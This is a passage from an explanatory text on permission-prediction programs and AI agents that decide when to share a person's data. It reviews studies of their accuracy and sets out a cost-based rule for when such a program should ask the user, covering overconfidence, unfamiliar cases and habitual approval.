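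The program also gave a probability for each prediction, and the proposed rule was to ask the user whenever the more likely answer had a probability below 0.6. Ten people had at least one such prediction. The program's median accuracy was 60% for them and 98% for everyone else, so low confidence was a sign that someone was hard to predict. But asking them every time wouldn't have been practical, because the phones received a request for sensitive data about every six seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest asking such people fewer questions and accepting more mistakes.

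### Letting the program act

In a later field trial, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues let a similar program control 37 people's phones for a week (*Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, 2018). When the program refused an app's request, it usually gave the app harmless substitute data, such as a recording of whale song instead of sound from the microphone.

Participants refused only 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier study. This is probably because refusing could now stop an app from working properly, though the participants and some of the data types were also different. Here too, hypothetical answers predicted real decisions poorly, and a program trained only on the earlier answers would probably have refused too much.

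The program on the phones had a median accuracy of 90% among the 31 people with usable results, compared with 80% for the ask-on-first-use method. The paper's headline figure of 95% comes from a reanalysis of the answers after the trial, using a better-trained version that never ran on the phones.

Allowing everything would have matched about three-quarters of the answers, so even the 90% is less impressive than it sounds. A better test is the *F-score* for refusals, which is high only if a program catches most refusals and is usually right when it predicts one. The program scored 0.50 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.45 for ask on first use. Most of the program's errors gave apps data the owner wanted to withhold.

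After the first 12 questions, the program's uncertainty was high enough to trigger another question only four times, once each for four people. Wijesekera and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had learned people's preferences. But about one prediction in ten was wrong for a typical person, so the low uncertainty looks more like overconfidence.

### AI agents that request data

An AI agent carries out tasks on someone's behalf, often by passing their data to other services. To book a flight, for instance, it may need a name, a date of birth and a credit card number. Because agents can request many more kinds of data than phone apps, a fixed list of permissions soon fails to cover them all.

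Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. They chose "always" for 56% of entertainment requests and 22% of finance requests.

The researchers then used a language model to predict 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 of these people. The model was given each person's background and earlier choices, along with recommendations based on people who had chosen similarly, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Without any earlier choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than a rule of sharing everything (69%). Choices from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

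Accuracy ranged from 80.1% for smart-home requests to 87.4% for work and productivity. These figures don't measure how well the method would do in a new domain, because the researchers tested the model on held-out questions but trained it on others from the same domain. The results for individuals suggest that accuracy in a new domain would depend on the person. Some people shared data at nearly the same rate in every domain, and the model was right 98% of the time for one of them. It was right 49% of the time for another person, who readily shared data about travel, health and their home but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life.

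### A rule for asking

Suppose a wrong act costs 10 and a question costs 1, in some unit that covers both harm and annoyance. If the program has a probability p of being wrong, acting costs 10 × p on average. It should therefore ask whenever

10 × p > 1, or p > 10%

In general, a program should ask when its chance of being wrong is greater than the harm of asking divided by the harm of a wrong act. Under the two-option choice formula, a program is 90% sure when the choice sharpness times the gap between the weighted scores is about 2.2. With a sharpness of 5, that takes a gap of at least 0.44. In the earlier examples, the frank reply at work led by only 0.20, so a program should ask before sending it. For the doctor, keeping her patient's secret led by 0.50, which leaves an 8% chance of error, so the program could act.

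With its threshold of 0.6, the phone program could act with up to a 40% chance of error. By this rule, that makes sense only if acting wrongly is at most 2.5 times as bad as asking.

The two mistakes may also differ in how much harm they do. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that a person can release withheld data later but can't take back data that an app has already received. Suppose wrongly sharing data does 10 units of harm and wrongly withholding it does 2.

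| Chance that the person would refuse | Average cost of sharing | Average cost of withholding | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Share |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Withhold |

With these numbers, the program should share below 10%, withhold above 50% and ask in between. *SmarPer* (Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues, 2017) describes an Android permission system designed to let users say which mistake they mind more and adjust how often it asks. The tested version left every decision to the user. It recorded 8,521 real decisions by 41 people, and a program later trained on them predicted 80% correctly.

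A question can be worth more than the rule implies if the answer also settles later cases. If one answer settled 20 similar requests, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.5%. This is a good reason to ask more questions early on, but only if the later requests are similar. Ask-on-first-use fails because it relies on the same assumption.

In the AI agent study by Wu and colleagues, the model's most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests.

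| Policy | Average cost per request |
| --- | --- |
| Act on every prediction | 1.49 |
| Ask about every request | 1.00 |
| Act when confident and ask otherwise | 0.89 |

An accuracy of 85% is therefore not enough to justify acting every time if a mistake is ten times as bad as a question. Acting only on the confident predictions is just 11% better than always asking, and the person still has to answer about three-quarters of the questions.

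### When the program is confident and wrong

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the program has only its own estimate, which may be far too low in an unfamiliar context. In an earlier example, an observer studied how a doctor answered a patient's brother but left privacy off the list of values. The observer's model gave a 92% chance that the doctor would be gentle with the patient herself. A program using this model would calculate an expected loss of 0.8 from acting, so under the rule it would give the gentle answer without asking. In fact, the doctor would have been frank 62% of the time, so the true expected loss was 6.2.

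Raising the confidence threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the program's confidence can be just as high in the unfamiliar case as in the familiar ones. The program also needs to check how much a case differs from those in the record, regardless of what the model predicts.

Suppose 90 of 100 requests are familiar and 10 are not. The program reports a 5% chance of error for every request. This is correct for the familiar requests, but the true chance is 40% for the unfamiliar ones. The table compares four policies, using the same costs as before. The imperfect check catches 8 of the 10 unfamiliar requests and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 familiar ones.

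| Policy | Questions | Expected mistakes | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the reported chance of error | 0 | 8.5 | 85 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Add a perfect check for unfamiliarity | 10 | 4.5 | 55 |
| Add an imperfect check | 17 | 4.85 | 65.5 |

Even the imperfect check prevents most of the avoidable loss. But no check can detect a difference in something nobody recorded, so in the doctor's case the check would work only if the record included who was asking.

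### Deciding from precedents

Flemings and colleagues built a system called ARIEL that acts only when an earlier decision implies the answer. For example, if someone let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. It works in three steps:

1. A language model uses the person's earlier decisions to rank types of data by sensitivity and recipients by trust. It also ranks senders, and the purposes and conditions of sharing. Where the decisions don't settle the order, it relies on general social norms.
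2. For each new request, ARIEL finds earlier requests that differ in at most one of the five parts of the information flow.
3. If the person allowed an earlier request that was at least as sensitive, this counts as a vote to share. If they refused one that was no more sensitive, it counts as a vote to withhold. The majority wins, and if there are no votes or a tie, ARIEL asks the person.

The limit of one difference checks for unfamiliar requests. If a request differs from every precedent in both recipient and purpose, ARIEL has to ask, however confident a language model might be.

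The researchers tested ARIEL on survey answers about smart-home assistants. They used 60 earlier decisions by each of 500 people to judge 5,000 new requests. For comparison, they gave language models the same decisions and let them answer "undetermined".

| Language model | Left undecided by the model alone | Left undecided by ARIEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 387 | 1,203 |
| GPT-5 | 79 | 1,190 |
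| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 1,176 |

ARIEL's extra caution seems justified. When the language models had to decide every request, their F-scores for sharing were 0.86–0.87 on the requests that ARIEL could decide and only 0.60–0.70 on the rest. Yet they rarely abstained when allowed to.

ARIEL was hardly more accurate than the language models on the requests it decided. With Gemini, for instance, both had an F-score of 0.87. Nearly all of ARIEL's advantage on the smart-home data therefore came from identifying when to ask. In a second test, on sharing students' data, the logical rules also improved the decisions, but ARIEL left 44–47% of requests undecided.

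ARIEL can still be wrong even when its confidence is high. The researchers examined 20 of its mistakes and traced half to a faulty ranking, often because the record contained too little information. For example, if housemates appeared in only one earlier request, the language model had to guess how much the person trusted them. A single ranking may also be too simple, because someone might mind sharing their income more than their social security number with a parent, but mind sharing their social security number more with a friend.

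### Guessing when there are no precedents

If a person has made no similar decisions, a program could have a language model guess what they would decide from a description of them. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this on 1,000 people from five earlier studies. It gave nine language models each person's experience with AI, attitudes to privacy and, where available, demographics, and had them predict the person's answers about sharing data.

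The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. This isn't comparable with the accuracies above, because most questions had four or five possible answers and the model had to pick the exact one. Descriptions of people's experience and attitudes raised the models' average accuracy only from about 35% to 39%.

People's stated attitudes to privacy were often less useful than their experience with AI, perhaps because people who say they worry about privacy still share a lot. The models did worst on health consultations, where mistakes could be especially harmful. Larger models and more reasoning made little difference in these tests, though newer models may do better. For now, it seems better to ask people than to rely on descriptions of them.

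### The limits of asking

The rule assumes that people answer correctly, but those who face too many questions may start approving everything. If a fraction r of answers are wrong, asking costs 1 + 10 × r, and the program should ask only when

p > 10% + r

If people answer out of habit and get 20% of answers wrong as a result, the threshold for asking rises from 10% to 30%. Extra questions can therefore make all the other questions less useful. If a request arrives every six seconds, asking about just 10% of them means one question a minute.

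Designers can limit the number of questions. In the SmarPer study, an app running in the background could trigger at most one question every 10 to 20 minutes, and the system didn't interrupt people who were typing or on a call. The field trial allowed four questions a day, and only 3 of the 37 participants said they found the questions annoying. However, the trial lasted just a week.

People may also misunderstand the question. In the same trial, 31% of participants didn't know that, under ask-on-first-use, their answer would apply to all later requests. Four participants suspected the questions were a way to extract information.

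A more basic problem is that the person may make poor choices. Olejnik and colleagues say that their system is meant to mimic its users, so if a user makes poor privacy decisions, the system will too. Measuring accuracy doesn't expose these poor decisions, just as it doesn't expose prejudice in records.

Users may approve an AI agent's request without realising that it includes data the task doesn't need. In Wu and colleagues' study, some requests included such data. Participants shared it 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, but refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. An agent is therefore likely to get a better answer if it explains what the task needs than if it just asks for approval.

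Habit and imitation can also reinforce each other. If someone approves requests without reading them, the program learns to expect approval for such requests, becomes more confident and stops asking. The program can break this cycle by occasionally asking about cases in which it is confident. Flemings and colleagues suggest doing this periodically to find out whether someone's preferences have changed.

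A few such questions can reveal a large error. Suppose the program asks about ten confident decisions in one context. The chance that it got three or more wrong is about 1% if its real error rate is 5%, and about 83% if the rate is 40%. The questions have to come from the context in doubt, since ten cases from a familiar context wouldn't reveal a problem in an unfamiliar one. They also have to be clear enough that the person doesn't approve these by habit too.

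Letting people review decisions afterwards interrupts them less, but many won't review them. In the field trial, 15 of the 37 participants opened the screen that showed what the program had allowed, and together they made 169 changes.

When a program's prediction is uncertain, it can also choose an act that does less harm if the prediction is wrong. SmarPer users could share a blurred version of their data, such as their location to within a 10-kilometre square, and did so for 27% of requests. If a less harmful act reduces the harm of a mistake from 10 to 3, the program can act with up to a 33% chance of error. In the doctor's case, software replying to the patient's brother could say that she will call him back, which would keep the secret and leave the decision to her.
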